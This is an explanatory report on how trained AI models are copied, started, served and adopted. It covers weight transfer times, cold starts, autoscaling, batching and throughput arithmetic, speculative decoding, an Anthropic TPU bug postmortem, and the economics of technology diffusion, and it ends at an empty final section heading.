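# How quickly deployed AI capabilities reach users: copying models, serving limits and adoption

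## From a trained model to a capability in use

An AI capability is something a trained AI model can do, such as translating a contract, finding a fault in a program or proving a theorem. Once a model is finished, its developer has to release it, data centres have to run it, and people and organisations have to adopt it before most of those who could benefit are using it. Computer engineers study the early steps. Economists and sociologists were studying adoption long before AI, and farmers' adoption of new seed was among their first cases.

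The steps take very different amounts of time. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the files of Kimi K3, one of the largest models that anyone can download. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, of the kind large data centres use, can transfer in about two minutes. Adoption can take much longer. According to data in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took around four decades to spread from almost none to 70 percent of US households, and the telephone took about six. AI adoption doesn't have to take as long, because chatbots don't require new wiring to each home. Even so, it may be years before most of a model's possible users start using it.

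### Weights, tokens and chips

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the outputs are good enough; after that, the weights stay fixed. The first and largest phase of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a set of files containing the weights. Copying these files copies the model, including everything it learned. A company can therefore make a second copy of a model for the price of some disk space, without the hiring or training a hospital needs to add a second surgeon.

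Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average a little less than an English word. It writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must compute with the model's weights again. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, called the active parameters.

Most of this work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications at once. A GPU needs the model's weights in fast memory right next to the processor, and that memory is expensive and limited. The amount a model needs is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that, at two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes and one with 70 billion fills 140. Cutting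 each weight to four bits loses some precision but lets the larger model fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip. Kimi K3's published files use about four and a half bits for each of its 2.8 trillion weights.

A model's developer decides who may copy it. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through a website or a programming interface that other companies build on. Only the developer and its partners can make the two-minute copy of a closed model, so every user depends on the chips those companies have set aside.

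### Stored copies, instances and sessions

Estimates of how many "copies" of an AI could exist often mix quantities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A stored copy is a set of weights on a disk. It does no work and costs very little, and a company can keep as many as it wants.

An instance is one set of weights loaded on a group of chips and answering many requests at once. The chips' memory is a constraint because it has to hold the weights, some working space and the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far that the model rereads for every new token. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) models four stand-ins for frontier systems on NVIDIA's H200 chip and finds that they need at least 8, 8, 16 and 32 chips. An instance may need more chips if it serves many users at once or works with very long documents, since either can raise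 the memory required to two or three times what the weights alone take.

A session is one stream of work for one user or one AI agent, and a single instance serves many sessions at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster of GPUs that holds conversations for a hundred virtual friends.

Suppose a company stores a model on 1,000 disks, has loaded it on 20 groups of 16 chips, and runs 100 sessions on each group. It has 1,000 stored copies, 20 instances and 2,000 sessions of the same model. Storing the model on another 1,000 disks would not increase the amount of work the company can do with it. Running another 2,000 sessions would require either 320 more chips or slower answers for everyone. The useful measure of how much work AI can do is throughput, the number of tokens a machine or a whole fleet produces per second across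 all users, which can't be inferred from the number of copies.

Philosophers face the same ambiguity. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware instance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses how a service may switch a single conversation back and forth between a standard model and a slower reasoning model. This matters for simple counting too, because one session can draw on several models. It is therefore safer to define a session by its stream of work than by the model weights it uses.

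### The stages, and what could make each the slowest

The path from finished model to changed world has seven stages: release, copying, serving, sharing out, falling cost, adoption, and effects in the world.

The first stage is release. A developer can use a model internally for months before offering it to anyone else, and may hold it back because of safety tests, legal risk or commercial advantage. Release is the slowest stage if the developer or a government withholds the model for longer than all the later stages take together. Copying would rarely be the slowest stage, but it could be if security rules prohibited moving the weights out of a particular building, or if engineers had to rewrite the software for an unfamiliar kind of chip.

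Serving a model means running enough instances for everyone who wants to use it, which takes chips, memory and electric power. Serving limits how quickly a capability reaches users when they want more tokens than all the suitable chips can produce, because adding chips and power takes far longer than adding users. In a shortage, someone has to ration capacity by price, queues, usage limits or choice of customers. Rationing can itself become the bottleneck, since a hospital with ready staff and enough money may still not be an approved customer.

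Cost also delays adoption, though less visibly. A model may do a task well for $50 when the result is worth only $5 to most people. If the cost halves every year, the task becomes worthwhile for them after about three years and four months. Until then, using the model for that task will not become common, even if people are enthusiastic and there are spare chips to run it.

To adopt a tool, people and institutions have to hear of it, learn where they can trust it, change how they divide up the work and sometimes get permission. Adoption is the slowest stage when a capable model is cheap and available but unused. Effects can take even longer to appear, because the AI's output may feed into a process that itself takes time. For example, a promising drug molecule still has to go through trials in patients, and a factory with a better design still has to be built.

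Delays add up when stages happen one after another. If copying a model takes an hour and approval takes two years, making copying instant saves only an hour. The stages also overlap and affect each other, so the bottleneck can move. For example, lower costs can attract new users whose demand uses up the available chips, making serving capacity the bottleneck again.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides the path more coarsely, into invention, innovation, and adoption and diffusion, with speed limits at each stage. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding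 AI as normal technology*, they argue that better models will not remove the speed limits, because many of them lie outside the technology. They grant that new capabilities now reach users' screens almost at once, but think this removed only one bottleneck and probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

Others expect much faster adoption. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without specialised training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds the argument that once AI automates some cognitive work, the gains speed up further adoption. It also lists counterarguments, including that regulatory approval, liability and the management of organisational change would delay adoption whatever the models can do. The speed of adoption depends largely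 on how much of the work of adoption AI can do itself. AI can already rewrite a firm's software or draft documents for a regulator, but a regulator's decision, a board's vote or a doctor's trust is harder to automate. If those take up most of the time, more capable models will speed up adoption only a little.

### Adoption, intensity of use and diffusion

Adoption is whether a person or organisation uses a technology at all. Intensity of use is how often an adopter uses it and for how much work. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, in both adoption and intensity of use. Economists call adoption the extensive margin and intensity of use the intensive margin. For countries, Comin and Mestieri's *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* defines the extensive margin as when a country adopts a technology and the intensive margin as how many units of it the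 country adopts relative to its size.

Different measures of AI adoption can give very different figures for the same firm. A hypothetical firm gave all 1,000 of its employees an AI tool a year ago. Half have tried it, but only 100 use it every day, each for one hour of an eight-hour shift, and the rest hardly use it. A count of firms that use AI would record this one as 100 percent. Counting employees who have tried the tool gives 50 percent, and counting daily users gives 10 percent. Measured by working time, employees use the tool for 100 of the 8,000 hours they work each day, or 1.25 percent. All four figures are correct, so someone who wants to call the year's progress astonishing or negligible can choose among them. The load on the chips follows the working-time figure most closely, because the 100 daily users generate nearly all the tokens.

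Economic history gives a reason to measure when a technology arrives separately from how intensively it is used. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in how late countries adopted new technologies account for a significant part of the divergence in their incomes in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the divergence came from differences in how intensively they used them. A working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, estimates that adoption lags shrank from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Intensity of use in developing economies is still only 53 percent of the level in advanced ones.

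*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that firms that have adopted AI also differ widely in how many workers use it, how heavily they use it and for which tasks. The phrase "capability overhang", common in 2026, has two meanings. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, uses it for the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them. Osborne (2026), writing for OpenAI in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, uses it for the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. Mollick's gap would remain even if Osborne's closed because everyone used AI equally little.

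### The logistic curve

When researchers plot the share of a population that has adopted a technology against time, they often get an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. The usual formula for it is the logistic function,

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

where P(t) is the share of adopters at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption finally settles. The slope b sets how fast the curve climbs. The date t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and it fixes where the S lies on the calendar. Behind the formula is a simple assumption about growth:

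dP/dt = b · P · (1 − P/K)

The rate of new adoption is proportional to the number of existing users, from whom others might learn of the technology, and to the share of possible users who haven't yet adopted it. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again towards the end, when few possible users are left.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts. Instead of the midpoint, he used an "origin", the date when a district had planted 10 percent of its corn acreage with hybrids. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains that with a slope of 1.00 the hybrid share climbs from 12 to 88 percent in four years, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight.

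Each parameter had its own causes. Parts of Iowa reached the 10 percent mark in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948, largely because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each region and started where they expected the most profit. The slope depended on how much farmers stood to gain. The ceiling was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only about 30 to 60 percent in the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land. A model's weights, unlike seed, are the same everywhere. The closest equivalent to local breeding is fitting a model to one firm's records, rules and habits.

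The curve is convenient for summarizing adoption but unreliable for predicting it. An appendix on genetically engineered crops from the USDA Economic Research Service repeats Griliches's admission that the choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary. Ceilings also move. Griliches expected them to change as better hybrids appeared, and better or cheaper models could do the same for AI. Even a fixed ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. For example, suppose two tools both have a slope of 1 per year, but one has a ceiling of 90 percent and a midpoint five years after launch, while the other has a ceiling of 30 percent and a midpoint at 3.9 years. After two years their shares would be 4.3 and 3.9 percent, a difference that most surveys would miss. After eight years they would be 86 and just under 30 percent.

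An adoption curve also depends on whether it measures users or usage. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers using hybrid seed rose ahead of the share of acres planted with it. Both shares had to stop at 100 percent. The number of tokens a person uses has no such limit and can keep growing long after the last new user has signed up.

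## How a model is copied and started on new machines

When demand for a model exceeds what its running instances can serve, its operator has to start more. The operator copies the weights to another machine, loads them into the chips' memory, prepares the software that runs the model, tests the new instance and then starts sending it users' requests. This usually takes minutes if the operator has spare chips and software that already works on them.

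### Moving the weights

Copying time is the size of the files divided by the speed of the slowest link. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released with open weights in October 2026, has one trillion weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model of that size fills 500 gigabytes, or 4,000 gigabits. A link of 100 gigabits per second can transfer it in 40 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, it takes 67 minutes. Real transfers take somewhat longer because they rarely get the full speed of the link.

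Copying a model to a hundred machines can take far less than a hundred times as long as copying it to one, because the machines can pass the file along a chain, each forwarding every piece as soon as it arrives. If a 500-gigabyte file is split into 1-gigabyte pieces and every link runs at 100 gigabits per second, the first machine has the whole file after 40 seconds and the hundredth after about 48. If a single source sent the file to one machine at a time, the last would wait over an hour.

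The weights then have to be loaded into the chips' own memory. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the disk speed in typical GPU servers as 2 to 10 gigabits per second for each GPU. The connection between a GPU and the server's main memory can carry 256 gigabits per second. If eight GPUs divide the 500-gigabyte model equally, each has to load 62.5 gigabytes, which takes 50 seconds from the fastest of these disks and about two seconds from main memory.

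### Preparing the software

Engineers call the process of starting an instance from nothing a cold start. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed cold starts for six small models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on servers that had not run them before. They used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. The starts took 57 to 85 seconds, of which loading the weights took only 5 to 11 percent. For a model with 7 billion weights, the 74.3 seconds went as follows:

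| Step | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the program | 7.5 | The server loads several large software libraries |
| Setting up the engine | 17.2 | A second process loads the same libraries again, connects to the GPU and reads the model's design |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 | The weights move from disk to the GPU |
| Compiling | 24.4 | The software turns the model's operations into fast code for the GPU |
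| Measuring memory | 12.6 | A trial run finds how much space is left for the KV cache |
| Remaining set-up | 5.7 | The software records sequences of GPU commands to replay later |

Much of the work of starting a model has the same result on every server. The compiled code for the 7-billion-weight model is only 34 megabytes, and reusing it saves a server 27 seconds. Kim and colleagues built CAIRN, a system in which the first server to start a model puts the weights and these results into memory that all the servers share. Each server also keeps a half-started program waiting, ready for whichever model someone asks for next. Cold starts fell to between 11 and 21 seconds. The test used only two servers and emulated the shared memory, so the gain in a large data centre could differ.

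Loading the weights takes up a larger share of start-up time for larger models. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) found that loading time grows in proportion to a model's size, while starting the program takes equally long for any model. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured total start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for around 70 billion and 300 seconds for over 400 billion. Slow disks are only part of the reason. On the faster of the study's two test clusters, the storage could deliver 50 gigabytes per second, enough to read the trillion-weight model in ten seconds. But the usual software reads the weights in many small, irregular pieces, one after another, and storage works fastest with large blocks. Reading large blocks and running several set-up steps at the same time made starts up to 7.2 times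 faster.

Start-up times also depend on the software version. Kabakibo and colleagues found that they varied more than fourfold across nine versions of vLLM released within a year and a half. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) puts a start at two to ten minutes for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, including the time to fetch the weights over a network. An operator whose traffic suddenly triples can therefore wait up to ten minutes for added capacity.

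### Automatic scaling

Demand for AI services is uneven. Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks of 2 to 20 times the average in public records of requests to several services. An operator that keeps enough instances running for the peak leaves most of its chips idle the rest of the time. Many operators therefore use autoscaling, software that starts and stops instances as demand changes.

If a new instance takes five minutes to start, an autoscaler that responds only to current demand always adds capacity five minutes late. To avoid this delay, it has to estimate demand at the time when the new instance will be ready. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* compared autoscalers that differed in one feature at a time and found that forecasting ahead by the length of the start-up delay helped most. More complicated forecasting methods added little or made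 things worse.

Operators can't forecast every surge. Zhang and colleagues studied a service where requests rose fivefold within two seconds, with no predictable pattern. One response is to store models closer to the chips. The system in *ServerlessLLM* (2024) keeps weights in each server's main memory and on its disks, and prefers to start a model on a server that already has it. It loaded weights 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than standard tools. But a server's main memory can't hold hundreds of models. When Zhang and colleagues ran this system on a real record of requests, the weights weren't in memory for 20 to 46 percent of loads.

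Zhang and colleagues' own system, BlitzScale, copies the weights over the network from GPUs that are already running the model. A new instance can start processing requests before it has all the weights. Neural networks compute one layer at a time, so a GPU that has received the first few layers can compute those and pass the intermediate result to an older instance, which computes the rest. In one test, BlitzScale loaded a 24-billion-weight model onto six new instances in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds when loading from each server's main memory. The new instances began processing requests after about half a second. These times don't include the long software set-up that Kim and colleagues measured, which Zhang and colleagues had reduced to very little by writing their own serving program in faster programming languages.

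Reported speed-ups depend on which system is used for comparison. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of the field, a system called FlashServe starts models up to 49 times faster than one that fetches the weights from Amazon's remote storage, and 3.3 times faster than ServerlessLLM.

Operators can also use these methods to replace an old model with a new one on the same chips. Ordinarily the server shuts down the old model before starting the new one, so users have to wait. Yuan and colleagues prepared the new model's software while the old model was still answering requests. Together with their faster loading, this made the interruption 4.6 to 11.8 times shorter than with the standard programs they tested. A developer with a finished successor to a popular model can therefore put it into service without waiting for new chips.

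### Moving to another kind of chip

A model's weights can be copied to any machine without loss, but the software that computes with them is much less portable. NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips differ in their instructions, their memory and how they connect to each other. To move a model from one type of chip to another, engineers may have to divide it differently among the chips and rewrite the operations that take the most time. They also have to check that its answers are still as good, because small differences in rounding can change which token the model picks, and one different token can lead to a different answer.

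Anthropic runs its Claude models on all three kinds of chip, which gives it more capacity than any one kind would. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse that August and September. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs.

The harder bug to find was in the step that picks the next token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token and chooses at random among the most likely. On TPUs this work is spread over many chips. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, had switched others to 32 bits for speed. The two sets of calculations sometimes ranked different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token could then drop out of the selection. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late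 August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a second bug. This bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic undid the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September, about ten days after introducing it, and for Opus 3 on 12 September. The other TPU fault, a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, lasted from 25 August to 2 September. The remaining fault was in routing, the last step in starting an instance. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change in how the system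 distributed traffic. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own services and Google's cloud on 16 September.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on a change and tries it on a small scale before deploying it everywhere. The tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the compiler bug could appear or vanish when an engineer switched on debugging tools. Privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to any one cause. The delays came from finding and fixing software errors, long after the weights had reached the machines.

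Users don't have to wait for a port if engineers finish it before release. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published the day Moonshot AI released the model's weights, gives instructions for running it on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. A model can be harder to run on older chips, even ones from the same manufacturer. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes trying to run the model on NVIDIA's older H200. The vLLM version failed because of a memory bug while loading the weights, but another serving program, SGLang, worked.

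### Running an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a company with suitable hardware can start its own instances as long as the licence allows it. The company doesn't have to wait for the developer to set aside chips, and it can keep the instances running after the developer withdraws its own service.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is a recent example. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, ranked it first among open-weight models on 27 October 2026, before its weights were released. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). From that day, other companies could add capacity for the model without Moonshot's help.

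They would need a lot of hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as K3, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. For K3, whose files are slightly larger at 1.56 terabytes, vLLM recommends eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X GPUs as the easiest set-up. The choice of chip matters partly because some chips have much less memory than others. The figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) work out at about 288 gigabytes for each chip in NVIDIA's GB300 systems and 186 for each in the earlier GB200 systems. Eight GB300 chips have 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for the KV cache and working space after loading K3. Eight GB200 chips have just under 1.5 terabytes, which is too little to hold K3's files.

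Even a much smaller model can need eight chips. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* covers an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion weights, most of them stored at 4 bits. The smallest H200 set-up it gives for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens has eight chips with 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, nearly twice the size of the model's files.

Operators with many users may want far more chips than the minimum. Moonshot recommended at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, according to the cloud company Northflank, because a larger group can serve more sessions efficiently. Few individuals could afford even eight such chips, but a cloud company may already have thousands.

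Publishing a model's weights doesn't create more chips to run it on. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had sold 3.4 million GPUs in its GB200 and GB300 systems, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran only the trillion-weight model, in groups of eight, there would be 425,000 instances. Autoscaling can't raise that limit. BlitzScale used 49 percent less GPU time than a system that always kept enough GPUs for the peak, but it relied on finding spare GPUs when demand for a model rose. Those GPUs are available when demand for other models is low, but not when demand for all models rises at once.

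## How many requests one serving machine can handle

An instance can serve a single user very fast, or thousands of users more slowly and at a much lower cost per token. The number of users it can serve at once depends on the size of the model, the length of the texts, and how fast the chips calculate and read their memory.

### Prefill and decode

Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store the results in the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and they can't start a token until the previous one is finished.

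For an input of 8,000 tokens, prefill fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for all 8,000, so the calculations take much longer than the fetching. When decoding for a single user, the chip fetches each weight, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and has to fetch it again for the next token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) counts about two operations for each byte of weights read. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so nearly all its arithmetic units sit idle.

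A chip can calculate with one part of the model while it fetches the next. The time for a step is therefore roughly the larger of the two times:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

Engineers call a stage compute-bound when computing takes longer and memory-bound when moving data does. Prefill is usually compute-bound, and decode is usually memory-bound.

Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means decoding for many sessions together. The chip then fetches each weight once to produce one token for every session. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with a 7-billion-weight model on an A100, NVIDIA's predecessor to the H100. Decode throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of requests in the batch. Prefill throughput barely changed, because a single request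 already kept the arithmetic units busy.

Batching has become more important because chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

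### The best batch size

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case: one chip, short texts and a model that uses all its weights for every token. The time to produce one token for every session in the batch is

token latency = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each weight takes, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C the number of operations per second and b the batch size. The chip has to read pN bytes however many sessions there are, but it does two operations per weight for each session. While the batch is small, reading takes longer than computing, so another session adds no delay. The two times are equal when

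b* = pC/(2B)

An H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. With one byte per weight, b* is 2 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²), or about 300. The number of weights cancels out, so the best batch size is the same for a small model and a large one. It is also the same at 16 bits, because each weight takes up twice as many bytes and the chip calculates half as fast.

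For a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights and an H100 rented at $2 an hour, Erdil's formula gives these results:

| Sessions in the batch | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | $1.35 |
| 30 | 412 | 12,400 | $0.045 |
| 303 | 412 | 125,000 | $0.0044 |
| 606 | 206 | 125,000 | $0.0044 |

Up to 303 sessions, each added user gets full speed and lowers the cost per token for everyone. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down without lowering the cost further. Real costs are higher than the table shows, because it leaves out the KV cache and assumes that the chip always runs at its advertised speed. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 70 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75 percent of their advertised bandwidth, which would lower b* to about 280.

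Models that use only some of their weights for each token need much larger batches to keep a chip busy. Such a model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Different sessions need different experts, so the chip still has to read nearly all the weights for a large batch. If each token used one expert in 32, chosen at random, a batch of 100 sessions would use about 96 percent of the experts. The chip would read almost the whole model but do only 1/32 of the arithmetic it would do if every token used all the weights, so it would need about 32 times as many sessions to stay busy.

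### Why more chips help only up to a point

An operator can make each answer faster by dividing the model among several chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and the delay grows with the number of chips. In Erdil's simplified version, the token latency for n chips at the best batch size is

token latency = pN/(nB) + 2Lrh(√n − 1)

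where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer (usually four) and h the delay for a message between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. On H100s, the formula gives:

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
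| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

Going from 2 chips to 8 more than triples the speed. Speed peaks at about 26 chips, so each user would get slower answers with 100. Ma and Patterson also identify network delay as a main limit on decode. The messages between chips are small and frequent, so the delay of each one matters more than how much data the network can carry.

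Network capacity matters when an operator wants both high speed and large batches, because the chips exchange more data as the number of sessions grows. In Erdil's fuller model, the fastest set-ups therefore use batches well below b*, which makes their tokens more expensive. Larger models are also slower, even on the best number of chips. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed.

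### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) applies the same reasoning to a much larger machine, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. This rack of 72 connected chips can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read its 13.4 terabytes of memory at 576 terabytes per second. It runs Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

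The rack takes 0.868 milliseconds to read the 500 gigabytes of 4-bit weights. It has to read them again for every output token, so a 1,000-token response takes at least 868 milliseconds, however many users share the batch.

Each user's KV cache adds to the reading time. After 8,000 tokens it takes up about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token. Reading it once takes about half a microsecond, which adds up to 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer. Moving data in decode therefore takes 868 + 0.5b milliseconds for b users.

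Computing takes about 1 millisecond per user in prefill. For decode, Epoch AI's article derives a figure of 0.3 milliseconds per user but uses 0.5 when adding up the total. Its published results for the best batch size follow from 0.5, which makes the total computing time 1.5b milliseconds for a batch of b users.

After loading the weights, the rack could hold the caches of about 46,000 users with 8,000 tokens each, or 2,900 with 128,000 each. But as users were added, reading their caches would make answers too slow long before the memory was full. If the rack had to read all 13.4 terabytes of its memory for each token, it could produce only 43 tokens per second for each user.

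### Overlapping the two stages

Chunked prefill splits each new input into pieces and processes one piece along with each decode step. If the rack instead finished all the prefill before it began to decode, its memory would be mostly idle during prefill and its arithmetic units would be mostly idle during decoding.

When a server stops to process a new user's long input, everyone else's answer pauses. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights, processing an input of 4,000 tokens took about 1,150 milliseconds, while a decode step for 32 users took about 200. Their system, Sarathi-Serve, avoids the long pause by first putting the next token of every running answer into a step and then filling the remaining space with a piece of a new input. Pieces of about 512 tokens were enough to keep an A100 busy.

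A machine's serving capacity is the number of requests per second it can accept while keeping the pauses between tokens below a set limit. In tests against the vLLM serving software of the time, Sarathi-Serve raised this capacity 2.6-fold for a 7-billion-weight model on one chip and up to 3.7-fold for a 34-billion-weight model on two. The gain reached 5.6-fold for Falcon-180B on eight chips, partly because chips that handled different layers spent less time waiting for each other.

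The size of the pieces matters because chips process numbers in blocks of fixed size. In some cases, a piece of 257 tokens took 32 percent longer than one of 256. Speeding up decode can improve total throughput by much less than it improves decode itself. The first version of the method, in *SARATHI* (2023), made decode 5.45 times faster in one test but raised total throughput by only a third, because the inputs were 50 times as long as the outputs.

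On Epoch AI's rack, overlapping the stages means that a batch takes as long as all the computing or all the data movement, whichever is longer:

batch time = max(1.5b, 869 + 0.5b) milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. The batch then takes 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds if the rack did the stages one after the other, and throughput is about 667,000 output tokens per second. With 100 users, throughput would be about 109,000 tokens per second. With more than 869, it would stay at 667,000 and each user would wait longer. If decode computing took 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5, the crossover would move to 1,086 users and the maximum throughput would rise to 769,000 tokens per second.

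The crossover falls to about 130 users when each request has 25,000 input tokens. Prefill then processes three times as many tokens and compares each one with more earlier text, so the computing time per user more than triples. The time to read the weights stays the same, so fewer users are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses spare computing capacity to produce several tokens each time the machine reads the model's weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that this made T5-XXL, an 11-billion-weight text model, two to three times faster without changing its outputs.

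The checking procedure makes every possible output exactly as likely as if the large model had written each token itself. The software accepts each guessed token with probability min(1, P/Q), where P is the probability the large model gives the token and Q is the probability the small model gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model rated less likely than the large model does.

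If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model guesses γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8 and four guesses, this comes to 2.95. Erdil estimates that at this rate, speculative decoding would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second for each user and raise the cost per million tokens only from $6.54 to $7.33. Epoch AI assumes a threefold gain in decode but an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times, because prefill doesn't benefit.

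These gains depend on the arithmetic units being idle. A large batch already keeps them busy, and every wrong guess wastes work. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that the speed-up for an 8-billion-weight model solving maths problems fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a steeper drop for a coding agent, from a speed-up of more than 2.5 times with one request to a slowdown with more than 32. In *JS²* (2026), as batches grew, even one guess at a time eventually made decoding slower on both types of chip tested, though the more powerful A100 could take larger batches before this happened.

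Speculative decoding therefore can't raise the rack's maximum of 667,000 tokens per second, which is limited by how fast the rack can do arithmetic, but it can help the rack reach that maximum with fewer users. If it cut the number of passes to a third and wrong guesses added no overhead, about 220 users would be enough instead of 869. It is most useful to an operator who wants fast answers or has too few users to fill a large batch.

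### Measured throughput and the price of speed

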